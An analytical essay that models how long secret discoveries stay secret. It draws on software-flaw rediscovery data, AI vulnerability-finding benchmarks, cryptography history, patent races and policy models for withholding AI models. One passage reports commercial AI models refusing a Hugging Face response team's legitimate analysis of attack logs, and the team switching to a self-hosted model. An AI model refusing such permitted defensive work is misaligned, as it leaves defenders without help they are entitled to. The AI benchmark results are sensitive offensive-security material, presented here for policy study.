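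Some second reports come suspiciously soon after the first. In Chrome, more arrived in the first week than in any other period. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. If others rediscovered the flaw at a constant rate of once every three years, the chance of a second discovery within five days of the first would be under 0.5%. People remember Heartbleed partly because of the coincidence, but a common input, such as a new tool or fresh interest in one piece of code, would also produce such pairs. Herr and colleagues note that bug hunters who follow a well-known researcher's work can see where flaws are likely to be. OpenSSL's records list only one of Heartbleed's discoverers, so the study's count leaves out this rediscovery.

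### Why the two studies disagree

RAND's group was collecting flaws that it could exploit, whereas people report all kinds of flaws to software makers. The public reports therefore probably include a larger share of flaws that are easy to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, support this. Participants rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity tiers.

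The two studies also differed in the software they examined and in whose discoveries they compared. Most of RAND's flaws were in closed-source products, whose code outsiders cannot read, while all of the flaws in *Taking Stock* were in open-source code. *Taking Stock* counted a rediscovery when any two parties independently reported the same flaw, and one of them could be Google itself. RAND counted one only when the public found a flaw that one particular group already knew about. A study that treats closely related flaws as the same flaw will also find more rediscoveries than one that separates them.

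A group called the Shadow Brokers revealed a small part of a real government stockpile when it leaked hacking tools from the American National Security Agency. The leak included five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had already discovered. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about the resulting 20%, and the sample is indeed too small to support a precise estimate, since one case out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

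A discoverer with a carefully chosen, hard-to-find flaw should probably start from RAND's range and raise it to allow for rivals who find the same flaw and keep it secret. The browser rates are a better guide for an ordinary flaw in popular open-source software.

### What repeat findings imply about the number of finders

If many people search independently and each has a small chance of finding a given flaw, the number of further finders follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of μ, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw is exp(−μ). A share p with at least one further finder therefore implies

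μ = −ln(1 − p),

which is the earlier conversion without the time. For Chrome, 10.8% implies an average of 0.11 further finders per flaw.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. One can test this by using the same μ to predict what share of the rediscovered flaws have two or more further finders, then comparing the prediction with the observed shares from Herr's team.

| Software | Implied mean number of further finders | Predicted share of rediscovered flaws with two or more | Observed share |
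|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 0.11 | 6% | about 20% |
| Firefox | 0.15 | 7% | about 30% |
| Android | 0.25 | 12% | about 30% |

Multiple rediscoveries are between two and a half and four times as common as the Poisson distribution predicts. Some of the excess may come from flaws that stayed unpatched for longer, or from hunters who submitted one flaw under several names to collect extra rewards. But the most likely explanation is that some flaws are easier to find than others, so a few attract many reports and the rest attract none. In that case, the formula underestimates the average number of finders. It is also unreliable for any single flaw, because a discoverer who learns that one other person has found the flaw should expect more people to find it.

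### Overlap between automated searchers

All of these counts date from before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven AI models the same task: find flaws in twelve core components of a Windows version from December 2025. The models made 248 findings. Of these, 110 still worked on a version released nine months later, which Kim's team takes as the test of a previously unknown flaw. After merging duplicates, these were 70 different flaws, and more than one model had found only 16 of them. (The paper's headline total of 146 unknown flaws also includes repeated runs of a single model.)

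An overlap of 16 in 70 looks small. If the number of models that find a flaw is Poisson with mean m, the share of discovered flaws with more than one finder is

1 − m/(exp(m) − 1).

Setting this to 16/70 gives m = 0.5. About 110 such flaws, or 61% of the total, would then be missed by all seven models.

But the Poisson assumption fails here too. With a mean of 0.5, the 70 flaws should have produced about 89 findings, not 110. Only one model found each of 54 flaws, so the other 16 account for 56 findings, an average of 3.5 models per flaw, compared with the 2.2 that the formula predicts. Again, half the models found the few easy flaws, and only one model found each of the many hard ones. Probably well over 110 flaws therefore remain undiscovered.

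For someone who holds one of these findings, the overlap is much larger than 16 in 70. Of the 110 findings, 56 concern shared flaws, so there is a 51% chance that at least one of the other six models also made a randomly chosen finding. Easy flaws, though rare overall, make up many of the flaws that people find.

For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had already inspected the same piece of code but never reported a flaw there. A rival looking at the right problem may therefore still be far from the discovery.

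A second benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), measured how often AI models can repeat another AI system's discoveries. It used 95 published flaws found by the analysis system of AISLE, the researchers' company. The researchers gave ten small, inexpensive models the relevant files and let each search four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws. This probably overstates how easily a rival would rediscover a secret flaw, because the rival would first have to work out which files to search.

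The flaws again varied greatly in difficulty. Of the flaws tested, 21 were found by all ten models and 11 by none, when the models had some background information about the code. If the flaws had been equally hard and the models independent, we would expect fewer than one flaw in each group, given the models' success rates.

This variation limits how many more flaws repeated searches find. A single search found about 36% of the flaws on average, so four independent searches should have found 83%. Four searches by one model found only 53%, about what 1.7 independent searches would find. Using different models helped slightly, because they miss partly different flaws. One search by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by the strongest model. Five rivals who all use similar AI models may therefore rediscover far fewer flaws than five independent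 rivals would.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a harder test with six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Three other models were given the right files and searched for each flaw three times. They succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 had five successes in 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 had one, and Kimi K2 had none. The identifier listed for the Claude model belongs to an older version, so its result may not be representative of Opus 4.7. Four of the six successes were for one flaw and two were for another. GPT-5.5 also found a third flaw while searching for a different one in the same file, which did not count as a success. No model found the remaining three. All three models are older than the strongest ones in the Windows study, and each search had a limited budget, so the low success rate is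 weak evidence of how long those three flaws would stay secret today.

### What cheap search does to the rate

Automated search is cheap enough for many groups that could never have employed a skilled researcher, which makes them possible rivals in finding flaws. In the AISLE study, twelve searches split between three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, not counting the cost of checking false leads.

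The extra searches mostly shorten the time that easily found flaws stay secret. Suppose that flaws are split evenly between the easy and hard problems of the earlier example, with combined rediscovery rates of 0.9 and 0.1 a year. If the extra searches multiply the easy rate by ten and leave the hard rate unchanged, the share of flaws that rivals rediscover within a year rises from 34% to 55%. The share that stays secret for five years falls only from 31% to 30%.

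Better models could then find the hard flaws. In the Windows study, GPT-6 Sol made 116 findings, while the next best model made 56. A much stronger model is a new enabling input that many rivals get at about the same time. Several of them could then find, within weeks, a flaw that years of human and automated search had missed.

The Windows study also roughly indicates how long flaws now last. Of the 248 findings in the December 2025 version, 56% no longer worked by September 2026, a rate of 1.1 a year, compared with 0.145 for RAND's exploits. The rate is still about 0.9 after excluding 27 findings that the models might have learned from published fixes. The comparison with RAND is loose, because flaws that AI models can find may be easier to find than RAND's, and the easiest ones count several times.

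The rate also seems to have risen during the year. Kim and colleagues identified 228 flaws in the December version that Microsoft fixed between January and September. It fixed 57 in the first six months and 171 in the last three, a sixfold increase in the monthly pace. If the hazard rate had been constant, monthly fixes would have declined slightly, because each fix leaves fewer flaws to find. Cheap automated search is a plausible cause, but the counts do not show who found the flaws, and Microsoft may also have been clearing a backlog.

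## Measuring rediscovery in secret inventions and scientific races

Software makers log repeat reports of a flaw, but nobody keeps a similar record of secret inventions. The evidence comes from a few secrets that governments and companies later admitted to, and from larger collections of cases in patents and papers where two teams reached the same result.

### Rediscoveries divided by years of secrecy

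Suppose a historian has a list of secrets. Each has a start date and either a date of rediscovery or a last date on which it was still secret. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, a secret that rivals rediscovered after t years has probability density λexp(−λt), and one that was still secret after t years has probability exp(−λt). With d rediscoveries and Y years of secrecy in total, the product is

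λ^d exp(−λY),

which is largest when

λ = d/Y.

The best estimate is therefore the number of rediscoveries, d, divided by the total years of secrecy, Y. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered add years to Y but nothing to d.

For example, suppose that 100 secrets each face the five rivals of the running example, and the data end after two years. Rivals rediscover about 63 of them, after 0.84 years on average, for a total of 53 years of secrecy. The other 37 stay secret for the full two years, which adds 74 years. Dividing the 63 rediscoveries by the total of 127 years gives the correct rate of 0.5 a year. A historian who left out the 37 censored secrets would divide 63 by 53 and get 1.2 a year.

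Historians often can't see the secrets that nobody else has rediscovered, so their estimates of the rediscovery rate are too high. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once further secrecy would clearly bring no benefit. Secrecy must often stop being useful because outsiders already have the same result.

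Fame also distorts the list. Clancy mentions calculus, natural selection, the light bulb and the telephone as prominent examples of simultaneous discovery. A list like this contains only rediscoveries, so it gives d but not Y. But people also like to retell stories about an agency that was decades ahead of the universities, and a collection of those would make the rate look too low.

### Public-key cryptography

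In cryptography, both the secret and the open discoverers left dated documents. Two people exchanging coded messages used to need a secret key agreed on beforehand. Ellis realised they could do without one if the recipient took part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he proved in an internal report that this was possible in principle. In his scheme, the recipient picks a random number k, looks up a matching number x in a huge public table, and sends x to the sender, who uses it to encipher the message. Only someone who knows k can decipher it. The tables this required were impossibly large, and Ellis did not know how to replace them with a practical calculation.

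Whitfield Diffie, at Stanford, had the same idea in May 1975, 5.3 years after Ellis, but reached it differently. Ellis had been reading a telephone company's wartime report on masking speech with noise. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls puzzling over how strangers could share a key and how anyone could sign a digital message. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had proposed a solution to the key-sharing problem in autumn 1974, but his lecturer could not understand it. If Merkle's proposal counts as the rediscovery, the wait was about 4.8 years.

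Clifford Cocks, a colleague of Ellis, found a practical method and described it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Recovering the message requires the two primes, which are very slow to find from N. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT described a slightly more general version, now known as RSA, in a memo of 4 April 1977. The gap was 3.4 years, or a month longer by Diffie's account, which puts their success in May.

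This wait depends on the previous one. The MIT group took up the problem in autumn 1976, when a paper by Diffie and Martin Hellman reached them. By then, nearly three of the 3.4 years had passed. The group solved the problem within several months, whereas GCHQ had needed almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. As in the two-stage races, publication of the idea let new rivals start at the last stage.

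The documents show no period when only GCHQ had its third method. Two people agree on a public number x, and each choose a secret number, a for one and b for the other. They exchange x^a and x^b (again keeping only remainders), and both can then calculate x^(ab), which becomes their key. Hellman thought of this in May 1976, and the journal received the manuscript of Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) on 3 June. Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ described the same method in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), a note dated 10 August.

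Ellis says that Williamson thought of the simpler method long before he wrote his note on it. Williamson calls the note much delayed, partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption, as he had no proof that his earlier method was secure. That earlier method, described in Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, was clumsier and used three transmissions, and Ellis says the simpler one came later. The true wait could therefore be anything from zero to 2.3 years, which is too uncertain to include in an estimate.

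GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, so a historian counting secret inventions in 1996 would have missed all three. Diffie also reports that the director of the American National Security Agency (NSA) claimed the agency had discovered public-key cryptography a decade earlier, which would make Ellis a rediscoverer, but nobody has offered public evidence for the claim.

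### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest wait involved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the American government adopted in 1977. The designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. In this attack, the attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds. The secret key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to each scrambling step. Some differences come out more often than others, and the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key.

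Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains why his team at IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret. The technique works against many ciphers, and after discussions with the NSA the team concluded that disclosing it would weaken the American lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started investigating the technique in 1988, about 14 years after IBM knew of it. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Biham and Shamir (1990), *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, a report of 19 July, describes the method, about 16 years after IBM knew of it.

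Others were finding the same method at about the same time. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the full method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. If the rate of rediscovery had stayed at 1/14 a year, the chance of two more finders within two years of the first would be about 1%. The rate had probably risen, perhaps because FEAL gave everyone a new cipher to attack or because one group's results gave the next a hint.

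DES also gave outsiders some clues, because IBM had published the whole algorithm. They worked out several of the unpublished design rules by studying it. A company that sells a product built on a secret insight gives rivals more to work with than one that leaves the insight unused.

### What three waits can establish

| Secret discovery | Known in secret | Discovered openly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
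| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 5.3 years |
| RSA-type method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 or earlier | Hellman, May 1976 | 0 to 2.3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988 | about 14 years |

Excluding the key exchange leaves three rediscoveries in 22.7 years of secrecy, for a pooled rate of 0.13 a year and a mean wait of 7.6 years.

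The 95% confidence interval for the rediscovery rate runs from 0.027 to 0.32 a year, or a mean wait of 3 to 37 years. Three rediscoveries would come this quickly only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, and would take this long only 2.5% of the time at the higher one. The interval contains the whole range suggested by RAND's stockpile of software flaws, but it is so wide that this agreement means little. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either side of the estimate would take roughly 100 rediscoveries.

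The disputed dates have only a modest effect on the estimated rate. Counting Merkle as the first rediscoverer and using the publication date for differential cryptanalysis gives a rate of 0.12 a year. Leaving out RSA, because its wait depended on Diffie's, gives 0.10.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the estimate could be much further off because it omits discoveries that are still secret. The public record does not rule out, for example, that agencies hold five comparable discoveries that nobody else has made in 50 years. These would add 250 years of secrecy and no rediscoveries, which would lower the rate from 0.13 to 0.011 a year and raise the mean wait to about 90 years.

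### Inventors who file at the same time

Patent records provide much larger samples. Until March 2013, American patents went to the first inventor rather than the first to file. When independent applicants claimed the same invention at about the same time, the patent office held an interference, in which three judges examined evidence such as dated notebooks. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, studied interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014. They compared each pair of rival inventors with a control pair, formed by replacing one of the two with an inventor from the same technology class who had filed within 180 days.

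The real rivals were 1.4 to 4.0 times more likely to live in the same area than the control pairs. Ganguli and colleagues take this as a sign that people who make the same invention have drawn on the same local knowledge, much of it unwritten. The person most likely to rediscover an invention may therefore live near the first inventor. The finding also makes it harder to call these cases independent, since all or part of an idea can spread through conversation without either inventor copying the other.

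Interferences are rare, partly because they typically cost over $650,000 in legal fees. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, put them at under 1% of applications and looked for a more common sign of a race. An American patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, so a competitor can keep working without knowing that it has lost, and then file for the same invention. The examiner later rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn used these rejections to find "patent twins", and concluded that 10% to 11% of patents were in a race. The share was 16% in computing, 13% in communications and 5% in biotechnology, according to MIT Sloan.

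These races support the assumption that rivals keep searching when the winner keeps its discovery secret. They are also evidence against the models in which a small lead makes the other firm drop out at once, although Thompson and Kuhn note that their method misses any race that one side abandoned early.

The average gap between twins would be almost useless for estimating how long a secret lasts, because the sample includes only pairs within 18 months of each other. The average gap in the sample would be about nine months if the true mean wait were 10 years, and eight months if it were 2 years.

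The share of patents with a twin is more informative, because it also reflects how often no second filing followed. If 10% of inventions attract a second filing within 18 months, the rediscovery rate is 0.07 a year. If the 10% includes both members of each pair, only about 5% of first filings had a follower, and the rate is nearer 0.04. Both figures omit rivals who made the invention but did not file, and inventions that nobody thought worth patenting. Two inventions may also count as a race when only a few of their claims match.

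### Scientists beaten to publication

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, record their results in a shared archive called the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes results from teams that lost a race and never published, which are often missing from other sources. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used it to find teams that had worked on the same structure and compare what happened to the winners and losers. They covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*.

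The losers were less likely to publish in top journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. But a 2023 draft by Hill and Stein found them only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

Both teams in these races had results to record, so the data can't show how long a structure would have stayed unknown if only one team had been working on it. But the data can be used to estimate the value of coming second, which is 79% of the value of coming first if citations are a fair measure. The earlier rule for when to publish assumed that coming second was worth nothing, so a discoverer facing the five rivals needed its finding to gain value by 55% a year to justify waiting. If second place is worth 79% of first, the required growth falls to about 16%. Scientists in this field can therefore justify holding and improving a result for much longer than a winner-takes-all model suggests.

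### Wartime secrecy orders

The largest known group of deliberately withheld inventions dates from the Second World War. The American patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications and cancelled nearly all of the orders when the war ended. An order halted the application's examination and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad (Gross 2019, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*). The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials.

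Gross found that secrecy reduced later invention that built on the original. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing his paper, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. An invention from 1940 could have spent about five years under a secrecy order, while one from 1945 soon became public. The longer secrecy should have made little difference if other inventors had quickly made the same discoveries, so the result suggests that rediscovery was not immediate. It does not give a rate of rediscovery. Later inventors might have built on an independent version without citing the original, and inventions from 1940 and 1945 may have differed in other ways.

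The later version of the paper, Gross (2022), also finds that firms under secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Forced secrecy can thus lower the hazard rate as well as hide results, because it makes the field less rewarding to work in. Gross concludes that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

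The same files could in principle supply the missing estimate. Assuming the orders lasted two years on average, 11,000 of them add up to 22,000 years of secrecy. Even at a rediscovery rate of 0.01 a year, there would be about 220 rediscoveries, and some rediscoverers would have applied for patents themselves. Someone would have to search the applications for matches. Since most orders ended with the war, nearly all of the waits would be censored, but the estimator allows for censoring.

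### Estimating several influences together

A single pooled rate treats a secret with one weak rival like a secret with twenty strong ones. Survival regression lets the rate depend on the circumstances of each secret in each year. One version is

λ = exp(β₀) × n^β₁ × x^β₂ × exp(β₃m),

where n is the number of rivals, x is what each of them spends, and m is 1 if an enabling input is available and 0 if it is not. Every secret contributes one line of data for each year until somebody rediscovers it or the data end. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed pattern of rediscoveries most probable. With only β₀ in the model, the answer is d/Y again.

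If rivals search independently and their rates add up, β₁ should be 1. A lower value would suggest that they duplicate each other's work. The coefficient β₂ is the elasticity of the rate with respect to effort, and the input multiplies the rate by exp(β₃).

Nobody has the data to fit hazard models to secret inventions, but political scientists have fitted them to nuclear weapons programs. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set for this purpose that divides a state's path to the bomb into exploring, pursuing and acquiring weapons. As in economists' models of multi-stage races, each step can have its own hazard rate and causes. A state that never takes the next step is a censored observation, so the many states without weapons also contribute evidence.

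The method cannot make up for a shortage of events, and only about ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons. Suppose that five of these acquisitions were by states with some advantage and five by states without it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of that advantage would extend by a factor of about 3.5 in each direction, so an apparent doubling of the acquisition rate could be anything from a fall of more than 40% to a sevenfold rise. Researchers at the American laboratory PNNL, who tested a model against Singh and Way's categories, had the same problem and added past years to get more cases. The extra years help to show how long states went without a weapon, but they add no acquisitions.

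The definitions of the events are also open to dispute. Jo and Gartzke's (2006) *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* uses two stages instead of three, a weapons programme and then possession. Hymans's (2010) *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* shows that the date of possession depends on the yardstick. In the 1980s, American intelligence asked whether North Korea would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, it was asserting that North Korea had weapons because the country had allegedly accumulated enough material for one. Such a change in definition can move a date by years, which can change the estimated coefficients because there are so few cases.

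Even with good dates, researchers using a regression might mistake effects for causes. A government may raise its spending because it is close to success, which would make spending look more effective than it is. Spending, the number of rivals and the available inputs also tend to rise together when a field becomes fashionable, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the case of nuclear weapons, the United States had shown in 1945 that the bomb worked, so every later programme was trying to reproduce a known success. The hazard rate for those programmes may be of little use in estimating the rate for rivals who do not know that there is anything to find.

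## Other routes to the insight, and what a delay is worth

The survival curves so far cover only the rivals' own searches, so they leave out theft, leaks, departing staff and copying from products.

### Adding theft, leaks and copying

If each route has a constant hazard rate and the routes succeed or fail independently, their rates add up, as the rates of separate rivals do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies this rule to trained AI models that a laboratory has decided not to release. The routes include a rival's own development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers).

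Suppose the five rivals in the running example discover the insight independently at their usual combined rate of 0.5 a year, obtain it through theft or leaks at 0.3 a year, and copy it from the discoverer's products at 0.2 a year. The total rate is 1 a year, so the mean wait until a rival has the insight falls from 2 years to 1. The first rival to get it does so through its own search 50% of the time, through theft or a leak 30% of the time, and by copying 20% of the time.

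If the discoverer could stop all theft and leaks, the total rate would fall to 0.7 and the mean wait would rise to 1.43 years, a gain of 0.43 years. Preventing only copying would gain 0.25 years. Doing both would gain one year, more than the sum of the separate gains, because closing a route helps more when fewer others remain open. For the same reason, security adds little delay when rivals are about to make the discovery themselves.

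| Assumed rate of rivals' own search | Mean wait, all routes open | Mean wait, no theft or leaks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 1.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 a year | 1.0 year | 1.43 years | 5 months |
| 5 a year | 9.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 days |

The discoverer has some control over these rates. The risk from departing staff, for example, depends on how many people know the secret. If 20 people know it, 10% leave each year, and 5% of those take it to a rival, the rate is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 a year. Telling half as many people would halve the rate. Copying can't begin until the discoverer uses the insight in something rivals can examine. If the discoverer in the example held such a product back for a year, the mean wait would be 1.14 years, about seven weeks longer than if it sold the product immediately.

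A theft gives the discovery to one rival, while a public leak gives it to all of them at once. A public leak rate of 0.1 a year would cut the average time until all five rivals have the discovery from nearly 23 years to about 8.

A stolen document may not be enough to use the discovery. Commey points out that a route with several steps takes the sum of their durations, and a route with several requirements takes as long as the slowest one. Either way, the hazard rate is generally no longer constant. For example, a thief who needs six months to make a stolen method work poses no threat in the first six months. The thief lacks the know-how of a rival that did the research, so would probably need about as long to make the method work as a reader of a published paper. The delay from withholding is then close to the full time until the theft.

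Adding the rates is wrong if one event can open several routes. For example, a rumour of success might lead a rival both to search harder and to try to steal the answer. The routes are then linked, as with an enabling input that arrives on an unknown date, and the discoverer would need to estimate the chance of the rumour separately.

### When the holder plans to publish

Many discoverers intend to publish eventually, for example once a patch is ready. Secrecy then ends on the planned date D or when a rival first obtains the discovery, whichever is earlier. The expected length of secrecy is the area under the survival curve up to D:

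[1 − exp(−λD)]/λ.

This cannot exceed D, however good the discoverer's security is. The table uses a rate of 1 a year for all routes combined and 0.7 a year without theft and leaks.

| Planned disclosure | Expected secrecy, all routes open | Expected secrecy, no theft or leaks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 0.39 years | 0.42 years | 10 days |
| After 1 year | 0.63 years | 0.72 years | 1 month |
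| After 2 years | 0.86 years | 1.08 years | 2.5 months |
| Never | 1.00 year | 1.43 years | 5 months |

A disclosure date also makes uncertainty about the rate less important. With independent search alone, the mean wait was 2 years when the discoverer knew the rate exactly and 4 years under the vague gamma prior. If the discoverer will publish after a year, the expected length of secrecy is 0.79 years with the known rate and 0.80 with the vague prior. These figures are close because the vague prior raises the mean wait through a long tail, which publication cuts off.

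### Potency and counterfactual rarity

How much a delay is worth depends on what rivals would do with the discovery. A screening test for information hazards uses two criteria, "potency" and "counterfactual rarity". Potency is how much the information could affect the world, based on how many people it would affect, how strongly and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is high if few other people have the information or would soon get it. Under this test, secrecy needs careful thought only when both are high. For example, the knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent but no longer rare, so controlling nuclear materials makes more sense than trying to hide the idea.

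In the survival model, potency corresponds to the harm per year once rivals can use the discovery. Counterfactual rarity combines the chance that nobody else has the discovery today, which is the starting height of the curve, with the rate at which others will obtain it. If the harm per year is constant, withholding prevents an expected harm of roughly the harm per year times the mean delay.

This product can give a different answer from a test that requires both criteria to be high. Suppose one discovery would do 100 units of harm a year and rivals will have it in a week. Another would do 1 unit a year and rivals will need two years. Withholding prevents about 2 units of harm in each case, even though the first discovery is not at all rare. A potent discovery can therefore be worth withholding for a few days.

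Other questions from the literature on dangerous information also correspond to parts of the model:

| Question | Quantity in the model |
|---|---|
| How much harm could the information do? | Harm per year of access |
| Does anyone else have it already? | Starting height of the survival curve |
| Would attackers obtain it anyway? | Total rate over all routes |
| Are the likely attackers few and skilled, or many and unskilled? | A separate rate for each group |
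| Could attackers put a published version to use? | Time from publication to use |
| Can defenders build a fix and spread it? | Rate at which defences become ready |

Shevlane and Dafoe call the third of these questions "counterfactual possession". Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it in another research group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend leaving out the last possibility, and doing so can change the answer considerably. If attackers would get the knowledge by any of these routes at a total rate of 1 a year, and half of that rate comes from groups that would publish, one group withholding alone delays attackers by a year on average, but the delay is two years if every group withholds.

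Lewis and colleagues compare potency in two of their biological cases. They think the worst realistic use of a new botulinum toxin would be as a weapon of terror, because earlier weapons programmes struggled to spread even very lethal toxins. A vaccine-resistant smallpox based on the mousepox work could threaten civilisation, so they want a stronger justification for publishing that result. They also advise scientists to forecast the hazard. A finding may be harmless today because using it requires an expensive technique, but the danger will grow if the technique soon becomes cheap. In the model, that change would shorten both the time to discover the finding and the time to use it.

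They advise disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. This may mean checking who gets access, or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it. A single estimate of the delay is not enough to follow this advice, because secrecy also delays the people who would build defences.

### When secrecy delays defenders more

The botulinum toxin case shows how this can happen. Two papers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because no antitoxin was available, the researchers got permission to leave the toxin's genetic sequence out of the public databases, but withholding it also severely limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin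 worked against it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each obtain a substitute for a withheld AI model at their own constant rate. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Access that begins at time T and lasts forever is worth exp(−rT)/r discounted years, where r is the discount rate. Averaging this over all possible waits gives a group with rate λ a total of

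λ/[r(λ + r)].

Immediate release would give everyone 1/r discounted years of access. Withholding reduces a group's access by 1/(λ + r), which is the mean wait, 1/λ, with the discount rate added to the hazard rate. The group with fewer other routes to the insight therefore always loses more. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95.

That does not settle whether to release, because a year of access for an adversary may do much more harm than a year of access for a defender prevents. If adversaries have the total rate of 1 a year, defenders have a rate of 0.2, and the discount rate is 5%, withholding deprives adversaries of 0.95 discounted years of access and defenders of 4. Withholding is worthwhile only if an adversary does more than 4.2 times as much harm in a year as a defender prevents. If the two rates were swapped, it would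 be worthwhile even if an adversary did only a quarter as much harm as a defender prevented.

The strongest argument for withholding often concerns opportunists who could use a published method but have no other way to get it. Their rate of getting it without publication is close to zero, so secrecy denies them nearly all of the 20 discounted years that release would have given them. Commey counts their misuse as a separate harm from release. A defender's advantage over a state agency may matter little if publication also equips thousands of petty criminals.

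Commey then derives how quickly adversaries must be able to find substitutes for release to become the better choice. Let H be the total discounted harm they would do if release gave them access at once. Let G be the net value of everything else that release changes, including the benefits to defenders and other users, misuse by opportunists, and the cost of being unable to recall the model. If adversaries have a combined rate a, withholding prevents a fraction r/(a + r) of H. Release is better when G is larger than the harm that withholding prevents, which happens once a exceeds

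r(H/G − 1).

For example, if H is 100, G is 40 and the discount rate is 35%, the threshold is 0.53 a year. Release is better if adversaries would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold falls to 0.075, and release is better even if they would need 13 years.

This sensitivity comes from the assumption that harm continues forever once adversaries have access. At a low discount rate, which counts distant harm almost as much as present harm, a few years' delay prevents only a small share of the total. If a defence will end the harm within a few years, the delay prevents a much larger share, and a high discount rate can roughly represent this.

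The threshold exists only if G is positive but smaller than H. If misuse by opportunists makes G negative, withholding is better even if adversaries already have a substitute, while release is better whenever G exceeds H, even if they could never get one. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result for software updates that reveal a flaw. In its model of software makers, users and a hacker, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws.

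An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that restrictions hold back defenders. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 attacker events. According to Commey, commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands, and the team finished the work with a model it ran itself. But nobody measured how much the refusals delayed the team. The refusals also came from safeguards on models that the team could otherwise use, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of keeping a discovery secret.

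The possibility that a threat will arise naturally can be another reason to publish. In 2011 researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals in the laboratory. The mutations already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them. Secrecy cannot slow evolution, and it could keep health agencies from learning which mutations to watch for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because publication would also help anyone who wanted to build such a virus.

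### Getting a defence out first

A discoverer can try to help defenders without helping attackers by telling a few defenders first and publishing later. For this to give them a head start, they must have a defence in place before adversaries obtain the discovery and before the publication date. Commey assumes that the defence takes an exponential time with rate μ. Defenders and adversaries are then like two rivals in a memoryless race, so the chance that the defence comes first within a window of length τ follows the earlier formula for a rival's chance of being first:

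[μ/(μ + a)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + a)τ)].

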